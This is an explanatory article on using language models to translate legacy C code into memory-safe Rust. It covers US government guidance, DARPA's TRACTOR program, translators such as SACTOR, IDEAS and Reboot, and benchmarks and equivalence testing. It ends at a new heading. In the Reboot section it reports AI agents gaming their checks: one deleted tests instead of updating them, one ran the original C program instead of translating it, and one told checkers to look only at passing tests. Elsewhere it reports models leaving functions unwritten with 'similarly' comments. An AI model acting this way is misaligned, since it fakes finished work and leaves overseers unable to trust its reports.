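# Using AI to port legacy code to memory-safe languages such as Rust

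## Why governments advise memory-safe languages, and how AI translation became a funding idea (to 2023)

Porting a program means rewriting it in another programming language while keeping what it does. Most attention goes to old programs in C and C++, languages from the 1970s and 1980s that leave memory management to the programmer. Operating systems, browsers and network equipment depend on code in these languages. Neither language guarantees *memory safety*, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not, such as memory past the end of an array or memory it has already freed. Python, Java, Go, Swift and Rust largely guarantee it. Rust is the usual destination for old C code because it runs at a similar speed and needs no garbage collector, a background process that reclaims unused memory and can make a program pause. Because rewriting by hand is slow and expensive,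 companies, researchers and the US government have looked since about 2023 to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to do the work.

### A password check that lets anyone in

*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Dan Wallach's slides for the 2026 NDSS security symposium, illustrates a memory error with a C program of about a dozen lines. Wallach is a program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The program sets aside eight bytes of memory, called a *buffer*, for a password, and sets a number called `success` to zero. It copies the user's input into the buffer with `strcpy`, a standard C function that copies until it reaches the zero byte at the end of the text, regardless of the buffer's size. The program then compares the buffer with the right password, sets `success` to 1 if they match, and prints a welcome if `success` is not zero.

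If a user types twelve letters, the first eight fill the buffer and the other four overwrite the memory after it. If the compiler put `success` there, it now contains letters. The password comparison fails, but `success` is no longer zero, so the program lets in a user who doesn't know the password.

The "if" matters because writing past the end of an array is *undefined behaviour*. The C standard prescribes no result for it, so the compiled program may do anything, including appear to work. Wallach's example has a second overflow that does appear to work. The correct password, "s3cr8tpw", is eight characters long, and `strcpy` adds a closing zero byte, so entering it writes nine bytes into an eight-byte buffer. If the extra zero lands on a flag that is already zero, nobody notices. Errors like this can remain in a program for years and pass every test.

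Overflow and *use-after-free* are the two main families of memory error. In a use-after-free, one part of a program returns memory to the system while another part still holds its address. The system reuses the memory for something else, and the second part then reads or changes unrelated data. An attacker who can choose what goes into the reused memory can sometimes take over the program.

### What Rust prevents, and what it leaves

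Wallach gave the password program to Google's Gemini model and asked for safe, idiomatic Rust, the kind a skilled Rust programmer would write. He judged the result perfect. The translation stores the password as a string that records its own length and takes as much memory as it needs, so there is no fixed buffer to overrun. When a Rust program does use a fixed array, a *bounds check* prevents access outside it. For example, a request for item 11 of a ten-item array stops the program with an error instead of accessing adjacent memory.

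Against use-after-free Rust relies on *ownership and borrowing*, rules that the compiler enforces before the program ever runs. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the value, either many readers at once or a single writer, and no loan may outlast the owner. A few lines show the rules at work:

```rust
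let mut list = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &list[0];
list.push(4);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the first item of a list. The third line adds an item. If the list has outgrown its memory, the program must move everything to a bigger block and free the old one, which would leave `first` pointing at freed memory. The equivalent C++ compiles and works until the list has to move. Rust's compiler rejects the program because the third line changes a list that `first` is still borrowing.

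Rust has the keyword `unsafe` for necessary operations that the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library. Inside an unsafe block, the programmer may follow a raw pointer (a memory address without ownership rules), call C functions, and do a few other things that the compiler otherwise forbids. Google's Jeff Vander Stoep points out in *Rust in Android* (2025) that most of the usual checks still apply. However, the programmer is responsible for the memory safety of the extra operations. The keyword also shows reviewers where to look for memory errors, but this doesn't help if the whole program is unsafe, which becomes a serious problem when machines do the translating.

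According to Wallach, safe Rust would eliminate overflows, use-after-free and type confusion (treating data of one kind as another), and would reduce several other kinds of bug. It does not prevent logic errors. Gemini's Rust version, for example, still has the password in the source code, where anyone who obtains the code can read it. Rust programs can also crash when a check fails. Programmers can call `unwrap()` to take a value out of a container that may be empty, and the program stops if it is. A crash of this kind led to an outage in November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic. A crash is much better than a break-in, but customers still lose access to the website.

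### Where the 70% figure comes from

People who argue for memory-safe languages nearly always say that about 70% of serious vulnerabilities are memory errors. The best-known source of this figure is Microsoft. At a conference in 2019, it revealed that memory errors made up 70% of its vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance sheet *Software Memory Safety* (2023). Google found a similar share in its Chrome browser.

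*The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, gives more counts. In an analysis of vulnerabilities at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 32 of 34 critical or high-severity bugs were memory errors. Google's Project Zero team attributed 67% of the zero-day vulnerabilities of 2021, which attackers used before a fix existed, to memory errors.

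These counts agree well, but they come from browsers and operating systems, written mostly in C and C++ by a few very large companies. The 70% figure does not apply to software in general. An online shop written in PHP, for example, has different security problems. In 2024, Google applied the figure specifically to severe vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe codebases. The figure is also a share of catalogued vulnerabilities, which is a poor measure of harm. A better measure is probably another of Google's internal estimates, that memory errors make up 75% of the catalogued vulnerabilities used in zero-day exploits.

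### The official advice, 2022 to 2026

Changing languages came late, after the dozen other remedies that Wallach lists. CISA and its partners explained why each of those falls short. Fuzzing, which runs a program on random or malformed input to make it fail, finds many overflows but cannot show that none remain. Address randomization moves a program's parts to new memory addresses on every run so that attackers don't know where they are, but attackers get around this by making the program leak an address. Sandboxes limit the damage from an attack, but only until an attacker finds a way out.

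The NSA (2022) published the first version of its guidance on 10 November 2022. It advised organisations to consider a strategic shift from C and C++ to a memory-safe language "when possible", and to harden the remaining C and C++ code with testing tools and compiler options. It acknowledged that programmers would need training, would work more slowly at first and would make beginners' mistakes.

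In December 2023 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand urged every software manufacturer to publish a *memory safe roadmap*, signed by a senior executive. It would include dated phases, a date after which all new code would be in a memory-safe language, a training plan, and a way of dealing with the C and C++ libraries that most products depend on. For existing components, the agencies suggested running the old version and its replacement side by side and retiring the old one once the outputs consistently matched. AI translators would later have to pass roughly the same test.

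The White House Office of the National Cyber Director followed with a report on 26 February 2024. It called on the technical community to adopt memory-safe languages (White House, 2024) and asked researchers for better ways to measure software security. In a shorter White House summary, *ONCD Rallies Industry, Academia, and Civil Society to Join Effort* (2024), the office acknowledged that a memory-safe language may not be feasible in some situations.

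The strongest wording came from CISA and the FBI in October 2024. For software that serves critical infrastructure, they called it dangerous to start a new product line in C or C++ when a memory-safe alternative was readily available, and equally dangerous to have no published memory-safety roadmap for existing products by 1 January 2026. After 78 public comments, they issued a second version, CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), which kept the deadline but exempted products whose announced support ends before 2030. It also lists passwords in source code, the flaw that survives in Wallach's Rust program, as a bad practice. Although the agencies warned of danger to national security, they described the guidance as non-binding.

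In June 2025 the NSA and CISA took a milder tone in a joint guide (NSA, 2025). They urged organisations to consider whether memory-safe languages were practical for their circumstances, and stressed that adoption does not require a complete rewrite. They still wanted new projects to use these languages where possible, but acknowledged that other languages "remain practical necessities" in places (quoted in ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*).

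The roadmap deadline has passed, and the guidance set no penalty for companies that ignored it. The US government still gives similar advice in late 2026. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reported in September that the agency wants software makers to remove recurring weaknesses at the source, so that less of the burden falls on defenders. But Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led CISA's Secure by Design work and helped persuade hundreds of companies to pledge safer products, have left the government and now run their own software safety organisation, according to *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

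### Why the advice favours new code

None of these agencies told anyone to rewrite everything, most obviously because of the cost. Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Android's developers wrote in their documentation that rewriting all the platform's memory-unsafe code, then over 70% of the total, "isn't feasible". CISA and its partners told companies to start with new and smaller projects, where a team can learn the language at lower risk, and to move on to security-critical parts once it has the expertise. According to CPO Magazine, the 2025 guide similarly limits rewrites to high-risk components.

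Google has a second reason not to rewrite old code, which would hold to some degree even if rewriting were cheap. Its engineers noticed that memory errors in Android typically came to light soon after they were introduced, so most of the flaws in old code had already been found. If, purely for illustration, people found and fixed half of the remaining flaws every year, five-year-old code would hold one thirty-second of its original flaws, while this year's code would still hold nearly all of its own. A company that stops adding unsafe code will therefore see its total number of memory flaws fall each year without rewriting its old code, and spending $1,000 a line to rewrite that code would remove few flaws.

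Android is the main test of this idea, and it has gone well. Google concentrated on writing new code in memory-safe languages and left mature C and C++ alone. Reported memory errors fell from more than 220 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024. By Vander Stoep's figures, their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from above 70% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Since the count also fell, the smaller share does not just reflect other bugs becoming more common.

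Vander Stoep also compared Rust directly with C and C++. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, around 4% of it in unsafe blocks. Its developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in that code, an overflow in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, and fixed it before any public release. That is a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. A rate based on one case is uncertain, but even with five more undiscovered vulnerabilities, Rust's rate would be about 800 times lower. The Rust code is also newer, so there has been less time to find its flaws, but this should not distort the comparison much if flaws surface early, as Google holds.

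It is harder to say how much of the overall fall Rust explains, because Google was hardening its C++ at the same time. A bigger limitation for AI translation is that Google's engineers mostly wrote this Rust as new code. A machine translation of old C starts from an existing design and may contain a lot of `unsafe`, so Android's numbers are weak evidence of how safe it would be. If anything, they support the rival policy of leaving the old code in place.

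The case for leaving old C code in place depends on who is searching for flaws. Bugs that survive ten years of review and fuzzing are hard for reviewers and fuzzers to find, but AI tools may be good at finding them. If so, ten years without reported flaws is weaker evidence that code is safe than it used to be. The number of bug reports has certainly grown. *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026) reports that in September 2026 CISA ended its roundups and turned to helping companies set priorities amid an "AI-fueled avalanche of bug reports". This growth alone does not refute Google's argument, since most of those bugs could be in recent code. A large share of serious bugs in code that is ten or twenty years old would count against it. Even then, the owners could patch the flaws and keep the C code. Rewriting becomes the better choice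 if serious bugs keep turning up in old code, or if a rewrite becomes very cheap.

### OpenAI's list of ideas

In June 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program. It offered grants in increments of $10,000, as cash, credits for using its models or the equivalent, and strongly preferred practical defensive tools. Applicants were to plan on sharing their work for the widest public benefit, and projects on attack techniques were ineligible. The company listed 16 project ideas, including automatically patching vulnerabilities and finding security problems in source code. The last idea, given without further detail, was to "help developers port code to memory safe languages".

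At $1,000 a line, a $10,000 grant would pay for rewriting ten lines, and the whole fund would pay for a thousand. The idea made sense only if there was a chance that a language model could cut the price by orders of magnitude, or that a small grant could produce a tool that did.

It is unclear whether anyone received a grant to try porting. OpenAI's later page, *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, mentioned thousands of applications in earlier rounds, but neither it nor the original announcement named any funded project.

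Larger funding plans came later. In July 2024, DARPA announced a program to translate C into Rust. Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* proposed that the US government spend $100 million, or $1 per line, to have AI help move 100 million lines of widely used open-source code to Rust before 2030.

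## The DARPA program and the first language-model translators, 2024 to 2025

Programs that convert C to Rust existed before useful AI translators. The best known is c2rust, from the company Immunant. It is a *transpiler*, a program that converts source code from one language to another by fixed rules. It parses the C code into a tree of statements and expressions and writes the corresponding Rust for each. This works for most C programs, but few people would want to maintain the resulting Rust.

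### One line of C in three versions

Wallach shows the problem with a C program that greets the user by name:

```c
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
    printf("Hello, %s\n", argv[1]);
}
```

`argv` holds the words typed on the command line. Item 0 is the program's name, so `argv[1]` is the first argument, and someone who types `hello Ada` sees "Hello, Ada".

c2rust turns this into more than 30 lines. Many of them convert the command-line arguments into the form that C expects. Without its many type conversions, the part that prints the greeting amounts to this:

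```rust
unsafe fn greet(argv: *mut *mut c_char) {
    printf(c"Hello, %s\n".as_ptr(), *argv.offset(1));
}
```

This is C in Rust syntax. It still calls C's `printf` and still finds the argument by counting forward from a raw address. The whole function is unsafe, so the compiler vouches for neither operation. A skilled Rust programmer would write something like this:

```rust
fn main() {
    let name = std::env::args().nth(1).unwrap_or_default();
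    println!("Hello, {}", name);
}
```

All three versions behave the same when the user gives an ordinary name. Without a name, `argv[1]` is a null pointer, and printing it as text is undefined behaviour. Wallach expects a crash, though some C libraries print "(null)" instead. The c2rust version passes the same null pointer to the same function, so it does whatever the C program did. The idiomatic version substitutes an empty string and prints "Hello, ". That is probably better, but it changes the behaviour, and a translator faces many such choices in a large program. Even the c2rust version isn't an exact translation, because both Rust versions read the arguments with `args()`, which stops the program if an argument is not valid Unicode. The C program prints any bytes it receives.

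Literal translation also keeps the security flaws. If c2rust translated the password program from Wallach's other example, the Rust version would still call `strcpy` on an eight-byte buffer, and a long password would still overflow it.

### How a language-model translator works

The simplest way to use a language model is to paste in the C code and ask for safe, idiomatic Rust. In DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024), Wallach said the result was "often very good, but not always". Larger programs are harder to translate. *RustRepoTrans* (2024) tested four models on 375 translation tasks from real code repositories, with the dependencies included, and GPT-4's success rate was 41.5% to 56.2% lower than on simpler tasks. A model that answers a single prompt may also reach its length limit before it finishes the program. If the result fails a test, the error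 could be in any of several hundred functions.

Many research systems therefore split the program into pieces. *SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator that goes through the program twice, first to translate it literally and then to remove the unsafe code.

SACTOR first splits the C code into individual functions, data types and global variables, and works out which of them depend on which. It translates each piece only after the pieces it depends on. If `main` calls `check_password`, which uses a type called `user`, SACTOR translates `user` first, then `check_password`, then `main`. The model therefore has the finished Rust for `check_password` available when it translates `main`.

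In the first pass the model may use unsafe code, but each Rust function must accept and return exactly what the C function did. SACTOR can then put the function back into the C program through the *foreign function interface* (FFI), which lets Rust and C code call each other inside one program. It compiles the combined program and runs the project's tests. If the compiler rejects the code or a test fails, SACTOR sends the error back to the model in a *repair loop* of up to six attempts. A failure is easy to locate because only one piece has changed since the tests last passed.

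The second pass needs to know which pointers own their memory, and C does not record this. Two common C functions show why it matters:

```c
char *strchr(const char *s, int c);
char *strdup(const char *s);
```

`strchr` and `strdup` both return the address of some text. `strchr` looks for a character in `s` and returns an address inside `s` itself, which the caller must not free. `strdup` copies `s` into new memory, which the caller must free. In Rust, the first would return a borrowed `&str` and the second an owned `String`. To help the model choose Rust types, SACTOR relies on Crown, an older analysis tool that infers from the C code whether each pointer owns its memory, whether it points to one item or an array, and whether the program changes the data through it. Since the new functions no longer match the C ones, the model also writes a short specification of how the C values correspond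 to the Rust values. SACTOR uses the specification to build an adapter, then runs the tests again.

The first pass is much easier than the second. On libogg, a multimedia library of about 2,000 lines, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both produced working literal translations of all 77 functions. In the second pass, GPT-4o succeeded on 53% and GPT-5 on 78%. SACTOR did better on short programs. With DeepSeek-R1, the best model Zhou and colleagues tried on them, it translated 93% of the programs in one collection and 84% of those in another into safe Rust.

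A drawback of translating piece by piece is that the Rust program tends to keep the C program's structure. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), who built a translator for interpreters (programs that run other programs), point out that data in an interpreter flows through so many parts of the code that it often needs restructuring to satisfy Rust's rules. SACTOR also stops with an error if two pieces depend on each other.

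A more modest aim is to produce less unsafe code than c2rust does. *ENCRUST* (2026) reports that its translations of seven of the Coreutils, the basic command-line tools of Linux, passed every test and had 55% fewer uses of raw pointers and 46% fewer unsafe lines than c2rust's output.

### What makes C hard to translate

Some C pointers don't specify the type of data they point to. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) gives an example from a C library for arrays and hash tables, where one data structure has a field called `hash_table` of type `void *`. Safe Rust has no direct equivalent of this type. However, a search function elsewhere in the library treats the field as a pointer to a `stbds_hash_index`. IDEAS, the translator that Arvinte and Cornelius built at Intel, looks for such functions and adds them to the prompt. With this added context, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right type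 in all ten tries.

Data structures with several pointers to the same item are also hard to translate. In a doubly linked list, each item holds the addresses of the one before it and the one after it, so every item in the middle has two pointers to it. Rust allows each item only one owner. A programmer can count references at run time, or keep all the items in one array and refer to them by position, but either choice changes every function that uses the list. Arvinte and Cornelius found that a bad choice early on can spoil the rest of the translation, because later functions depend on it.

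Global variables cause similar trouble. Any C function can change one, but a safe Rust program must protect it with a lock or something similar, or pass the data from function to function instead. In a half-translated program, the C and Rust parts can also end up with separate copies of a variable they should share.

Macros are abbreviations that C expands before it compiles the program. c2rust works on the expanded code, so a name like `MAX_USERS` becomes a bare number and the comments disappear. A language model can work from the original source and keep the name. But a macro can stand for any fragment of code, including one that works on several types, so there may be no single Rust function that can replace it. SACTOR handles complex macros only partially.

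### The CRUST-Bench scores

Early tests of AI translators used small pieces of code. The 112 tasks in *Towards Translating Real World Code with LLMs* (2024) averaged 68 lines. For *CRUST-Bench*, Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used whole projects, taking 100 C repositories from GitHub that averaged 958 lines. They wrote a safe Rust interface for each by hand, with all the data types and function signatures but no function bodies, and adapted the C tests to Rust. A model had to fill in the bodies, and a project counted as solved only if it kept to the interface, compiled and passed every test.

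When CRUST-Bench first came out, OpenAI's o1 did best, solving 15% of the projects in one try and 37% with a repair loop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13% and 32%, respectively. Khatry and colleagues added newer models in an August 2025 revision. The table gives the number of projects solved out of 100, and the last two columns show results with three rounds of repair.

| Model | One try | Repair from compiler errors | Repair from compiler errors and failed tests |
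|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 15 | 28 | 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 23 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 | 29 | 40 |
| OpenAI o3 | 19 | 31 | 48 |

Repair helped more than a newer model did. When o1 received only compiler errors as feedback, 69 of its projects compiled and 28 passed their tests. Adding the failed tests to the feedback raised the number that passed to 37 but lowered the number that compiled to 54, because o1's attempts to fix the behaviour introduced new type and borrowing errors.

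Those were the typical mistakes. On the first try, 42% of o1's projects broke Rust's ownership and borrowing rules and 30% had mismatched types, and repair brought both below 10%. Repair was less effective against missing code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left functions unwritten in 44% of projects before repair and 46% after it, usually because it had reached its output limit. Some models wrote a comment saying that the remaining functions could be done "similarly".

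These scores are out of date, because the newest models in the table are from spring 2025 and the output limits that caused so much of the missing code have since grown. The benchmark was also easier than a real port in one respect: people had already designed the Rust types and decided ownership. Zhou and colleagues ran SACTOR with GPT-4o on 50 of the projects, leaving out those with features it could not handle, and had it design its own safe types. It completed literal translations of 32 projects but safe translations of only 8. Using the human-designed types, GPT-4o with Khatry and colleagues' simple repair loop solved 22 of the full 100. The two tests differ too much to show that the simple loop is better, but they suggest that a good interface helps a great deal.

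### TRACTOR

DARPA's program is called TRACTOR, for "Translating All C to Rust". Wallach dates the idea to December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release. DARPA announced the program in July 2024, took proposals until November and started work in June 2025. DARPA's stated goal on its *TRACTOR* page is "the same quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce". The kind of output c2rust produces doesn't meet that goal, however faithful it is to the original C. Wallach justified the program to Hurley (2024) largely by the cost of rewriting code by hand.

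Six teams take part, with approaches ranging from mostly machine learning to mostly programming-language theory. Intel's approach, IDEAS, is near the machine-learning end. It uses a language model for all the translation, but ordinary software selects which piece to translate next and what goes into the prompt. Every translated file begins with an instruction that makes the compiler reject any unsafe code. Where the remaining C code still has to call the new Rust, IDEAS puts the unsafe code in separate wrappers, which are to be removed once no C is left.

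Galois, which specialises in formal methods, works with Immunant and two universities. Its *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a tool that rewrites the code in small steps, some by rules and some by AI, and another that checks whether the Rust behaves like the C. A team led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison received $5 million for an approach that aims to prove translations correct, according to Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*. Two of its members also co-authored SACTOR. Aarno Labs (2025), working with researchers at MIT, relies most on program analysis. It uses its existing tools to build a detailed model of what the C program does before translating it.

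MIT Lincoln Laboratory judges the results. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) lists four criteria in rough order of importance: correct behaviour, safety, speed and idiomatic style. By September 2026 the laboratory had released three larger "milestone" projects and two sets of test programs, each containing tens of small C projects. The teams get some of the test programs six months before the evaluation but don't see the others beforehand.

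Reviewers score style by hand, from 1 to 5 on six aspects such as error handling and documentation, because automatic measures are easy to game. Okhravi and colleagues found projects that had switched off whole categories of style warnings. One team's translation contained a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that should have called it but did all the work itself instead.

In February 2026 Wallach presented the first comparison of the teams, on small C programs written for the purpose, some deliberately awkward. He said it was too early to call anyone a winner or a loser. Intel published more detailed results of its own in August. On the 80 projects of the second test set, each 150 to 3,000 lines long, IDEAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 73 translations that passed all their tests. When it could learn from test results during translation, it produced 75. With GPT-5.4, the same change raised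 the number from 63 to 70. Some projects had only one test, so passing was not always difficult. Even allowing for the different projects, these results are much better than the 2025 scores on CRUST-Bench.

Intel also tried IDEAS on a much larger program, a command-line tool built on libgit2, a library that provides the functions of the version-control tool Git. Using Claude Opus 4.6, IDEAS translated about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe code. The average cost was 55 cents for each of some 4,600 pieces, or about $2,500 in total. That is roughly two cents a line, compared with an industry estimate of $1,000 a line for rewriting by hand.

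The two figures are not directly comparable, because Arvinte and Cornelius deliberately left out the tests, so the compiler was the only check. The program compiled, and `git help` worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed at once. In one place the Rust compared the addresses of two items instead of their contents, so it always found them different. Both comparisons are memory-safe, so the compiler accepted the mistake. Some file-handling functions were empty stubs, which also compile. Repairs took eight hours of human work and another $6.50 of AI use, after which `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository. That is cheap, but it doesn't show whether the commands that nobody compared as closely also work.

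Wallach's February talk also addressed whether DARPA still needs TRACTOR when language models are "increasingly amazing". He answered that translating code is hard, but producing evidence that the new code is equivalent to the old is harder. Old programs often have poor tests, and if the code is the only specification, it isn't clear what "equivalent" means. TRACTOR has to persuade teams to abandon their C code, and they will want evidence of equivalence before they do.

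This is a good argument for the part of TRACTOR that checks translations, but a weaker one for building elaborate translators. In Intel's test, changing the model without test feedback gained ten projects, more than adding feedback gained for either model. SACTOR's success on libogg rose by almost half when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. A translator designed around the weaknesses of one year's models may be solving problems that the next year's models don't have. Okhravi and colleagues call full automation an aspiration and write that "human judgment remains essential".

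### The Great Refactor

In August 2025, Bradley and Sastry proposed the Great Refactor, which also relied on AI models improving. They argued that it made little sense to spend heavily on specialised translation tools when general AI was improving so fast, so the project would instead fund the use of whatever tools were best. A temporary non-profit with tens of staff would translate 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030, check the results and persuade people to adopt them. Of the $100 million cost, the government would pay $50–75 million over five years, and technology companies would contribute 30% to 40%.

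The organisation would start with libraries that much other software depends on, that have few maintainers, and that have enough tests to check a translation. Bradley and Sastry suggest parsers (code that reads files and messages), network protocols and system utilities, which have had some of the worst vulnerabilities. Wallach also puts parsers first. They handle data from strangers, and he attributes as many as 80% of catalogued vulnerabilities in C and C++ to handwritten parsers. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, came from code that used a length stated in an incoming message without checking it, which let attackers read memory beyond the message.

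Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save about $2 billion. They assume that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million, and that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors. With those assumptions, saving $2 billion requires the code to contain roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities, or one per thousand lines. That rate is close to Google's historical rate for C and C++, but Google argues that most flaws in mature code have already been found and fixed. If only a tenth were left, the saving would be about $200 million, still twice the project's cost.

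The selection rules may be a bigger problem, because libraries with one or two volunteers tend to lack good tests. The libraries most in need of help will therefore often be the hardest to translate with confidence. Bradley and Sastry proposed that the organisation build its own checking system and hire experts to review the code, and they expected human review to be the main bottleneck.

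## Checking that the Rust program does what the original did, 2025 to 2026

A compiler can check whether a translation is valid Rust, but not whether it does what the C program did. The owner of the C program wants *behavioural equivalence*, meaning the same results on every input that matters. Nobody can run a program on every input, and Wallach pointed out that old programs often have poor tests. Where the C program's behaviour is undefined, the translation has no fixed result to match.

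### An average that overflows

Many programs search a sorted array by repeatedly looking at the middle of the range that is left. If the range runs from position `lo` to position `hi`, the C code often looks like this:

```c
int mid = (lo + hi) / 2;
```

On most computers an `int` has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If `lo` is 1,500,000,000 and `hi` is 2,000,000,000, each number fits but their sum does not. Overflowing a signed integer is undefined behaviour in C, though the compiled program usually wraps around, giving a result 4,294,967,296 (2^32) less than the true sum.

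The same expression in Rust has a defined result that depends on the build. A default debug build, which programmers use during development, checks for overflow and *panics* (stops with an error). A default release build, which users get, skips the check, so the sum wraps to −794,967,296 and the middle becomes −397,483,648. A careful programmer would write `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` instead, which gives 1,750,000,000.

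All three could be called faithful translations. The release build does what the compiled C program probably did, the panic exposes the bug, and the rewrite gives the answer the C programmer wanted. The rewrite is clearly best for an array search, since a negative position is useless, but it isn't always equivalent to the original. If `lo` is −3 and `hi` is 0, the C code gives −1, because integer division rounds towards zero, and the rewrite gives −2. C defines the result for these inputs, so undefined behaviour can't justify the difference. The rewrite is therefore equivalent only if the positions are never negative, which the translator can't determine from this one line.

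All three versions would pass tests on small positive numbers. A test of the whole search would need an array of more than a billion items to trigger the overflow.

### Passing the existing tests

The easiest check is to run the old program's tests on the new one. This shows that the translation works in the cases somebody thought to test. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these tests can miss.

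The translator Reboot works feature by feature rather than function by function, because a feature such as exception handling involves code all over an interpreter. It first cuts the C program down, removing one or a few features at a time, until very little is left. The smallest version of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, can only print text. AI agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate that version into Rust, then restore the features step by step and run the matching tests at each step. Other agents check the work, and the system prompts a person for help when it gets stuck.

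Reboot translated six interpreters into Rust with no unsafe blocks, and all six translations passed every test the system was given. The researchers had also written new tests, which they withheld from the system until the end.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Supplied tests passed | New tests passed | Cost of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 851 of 851 | 92% | $950 |
| awk | 6,332 | 279 of 279 | 79% | $714 |
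| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 134 of 134 | 79% | $463 |
| mujs | 17,090 | 187 of 187 | 75% | $958 |
| picoc | 8,486 | 154 of 154 | 70% | $971 |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 83 of 83 | 62% | $1,782 |

The supplied tests covered between 74% and 88% of the lines in each C program. The researchers also translated mujs without the feature-by-feature method, and that version passed all 187 supplied tests, as Reboot's had. They then ran both versions on 9,853 tests from the official JavaScript conformance suite, all of which the C program passes. Reboot's version passed 84% of them, and the other passed 36%.

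People stepped in 29 times across the six programs, for about five minutes each time. Only three interventions were design decisions, such as which unsafe operating-system functions picoc should drop. Six were to correct agents that had made mistakes, including one that removed 21 tests instead of updating them. When the researchers tried porting pocketpy without the feature-by-feature method, an agent ran the original C program instead of translating it. On a second attempt, the managing agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. A test suite is therefore weak evidence if the translating agents can change it or decide which tests count.

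Reboot did well on security when the researchers put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated it again. In the Rust version, 14 were gone, and four caused a different kind of failure instead of memory corruption. One of those four was an integer overflow that panics in a debug build and wraps in a release build. The remaining two still let an attacker crash the program through endless recursion. The model may have memorized some of the fixes, since they are public.

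### Running the old and new code side by side

*Differential testing* runs the original program and the Rust version on the same inputs and compares the results, so no one has to supply the correct outputs, as they would for ordinary tests. A tester can do this for a single function through the foreign function interface, which makes an error easy to locate.

The difficulty is passing the same data to both languages. Numbers are easy to pass, but if the C function takes a chain of pointers and the Rust function takes an owned list, someone has to write a converter. A faulty converter can hide a real difference or create a false one. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries*, faced a harder case when translating Go to Rust. A cryptographic key from a library keeps its contents private, so a converter can only read or build one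 through the library's public functions. They had a model write such converters and tested each one by converting values to the other language and back before using it.

*Differential fuzzing* generates large numbers of inputs automatically. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes a C-to-Rust translator that uses it, and calls the check "weak" because a fuzzer can only try random inputs for a limited time. How weak it is depends on which part of the program receives the inputs. A fuzzer that called the averaging function directly with random positive integers would trigger the overflow about half the time, but one that passed arrays to the whole search program would almost certainly never build an array large enough to trigger it.

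*ENCRUST* checks the whole program after each function it replaces. It starts from c2rust's output, so it has a working, though unsafe, Rust program from the beginning. It then splits each function into a safe inner function, written by GPT-4o, and a wrapper that keeps the original name and arguments and converts the data, so the rest of the program can call it as before. Each check compiles the program and runs all its tests, and if five attempts fail, ENCRUST restores the old function. Later it removes most of the wrappers, and an agent works on global variables and other problems that span several files.

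Mixing old and new code in this way can introduce use-after-free bugs that the original program may not have had. Suppose a new function takes ownership of some text that old code still uses. Rust frees the text when the function ends, and the old code then reads freed memory. ENCRUST prompts the model to always copy such data, but only the tests enforce this.

ENCRUST's translations of 15 C programs, totalling nearly 198,000 lines, passed every test and had 38% fewer unsafe lines than c2rust's. However, the tests ran only 945 of the 2,366 functions. For `pwd`, which prints the current directory, they ran 16 of 127. Eight of the programs were libraries without tests, so the researchers generated 1,000 inputs for each by fuzzing. They discarded inputs that crashed the C program, because a crash leaves no correct output to compare with, but this also removed many of the inputs for which people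 want memory safety.

Sartakov (2026), in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, also begins with c2rust's output and replaces it function by function, starting with functions that call no others. He names the method after the ship of Theseus, whose planks were all replaced over time. He tried it on iodine, a program of about 12,500 lines that carries internet traffic inside DNS queries, the messages that look up website addresses. Each new function has to compile and follow style rules, such as taking no raw pointers for its buffers. Then the whole program has to carry real traffic for at least 30 seconds. If it fails, the old and new versions both log what they do on the same input, and the model is shown where the logs diverge.

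The work took 37 developer-hours for 168 functions and 37 global variables. Testing with real traffic caught errors that the compiler could not. When Sartakov put three global variables behind locks at the same time, the program compiled and connected but transferred no data, because parts of it were waiting for locks that would never be released. Safe Rust does not prevent such *deadlocks*. He found the cause by going back and changing one variable at a time, testing after each change. This is a single program, however, and a 30-second test is short for software that may run for months. A deadlock that needs an unusual sequence of messages could easily be missed.

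### From a reference version to a proof

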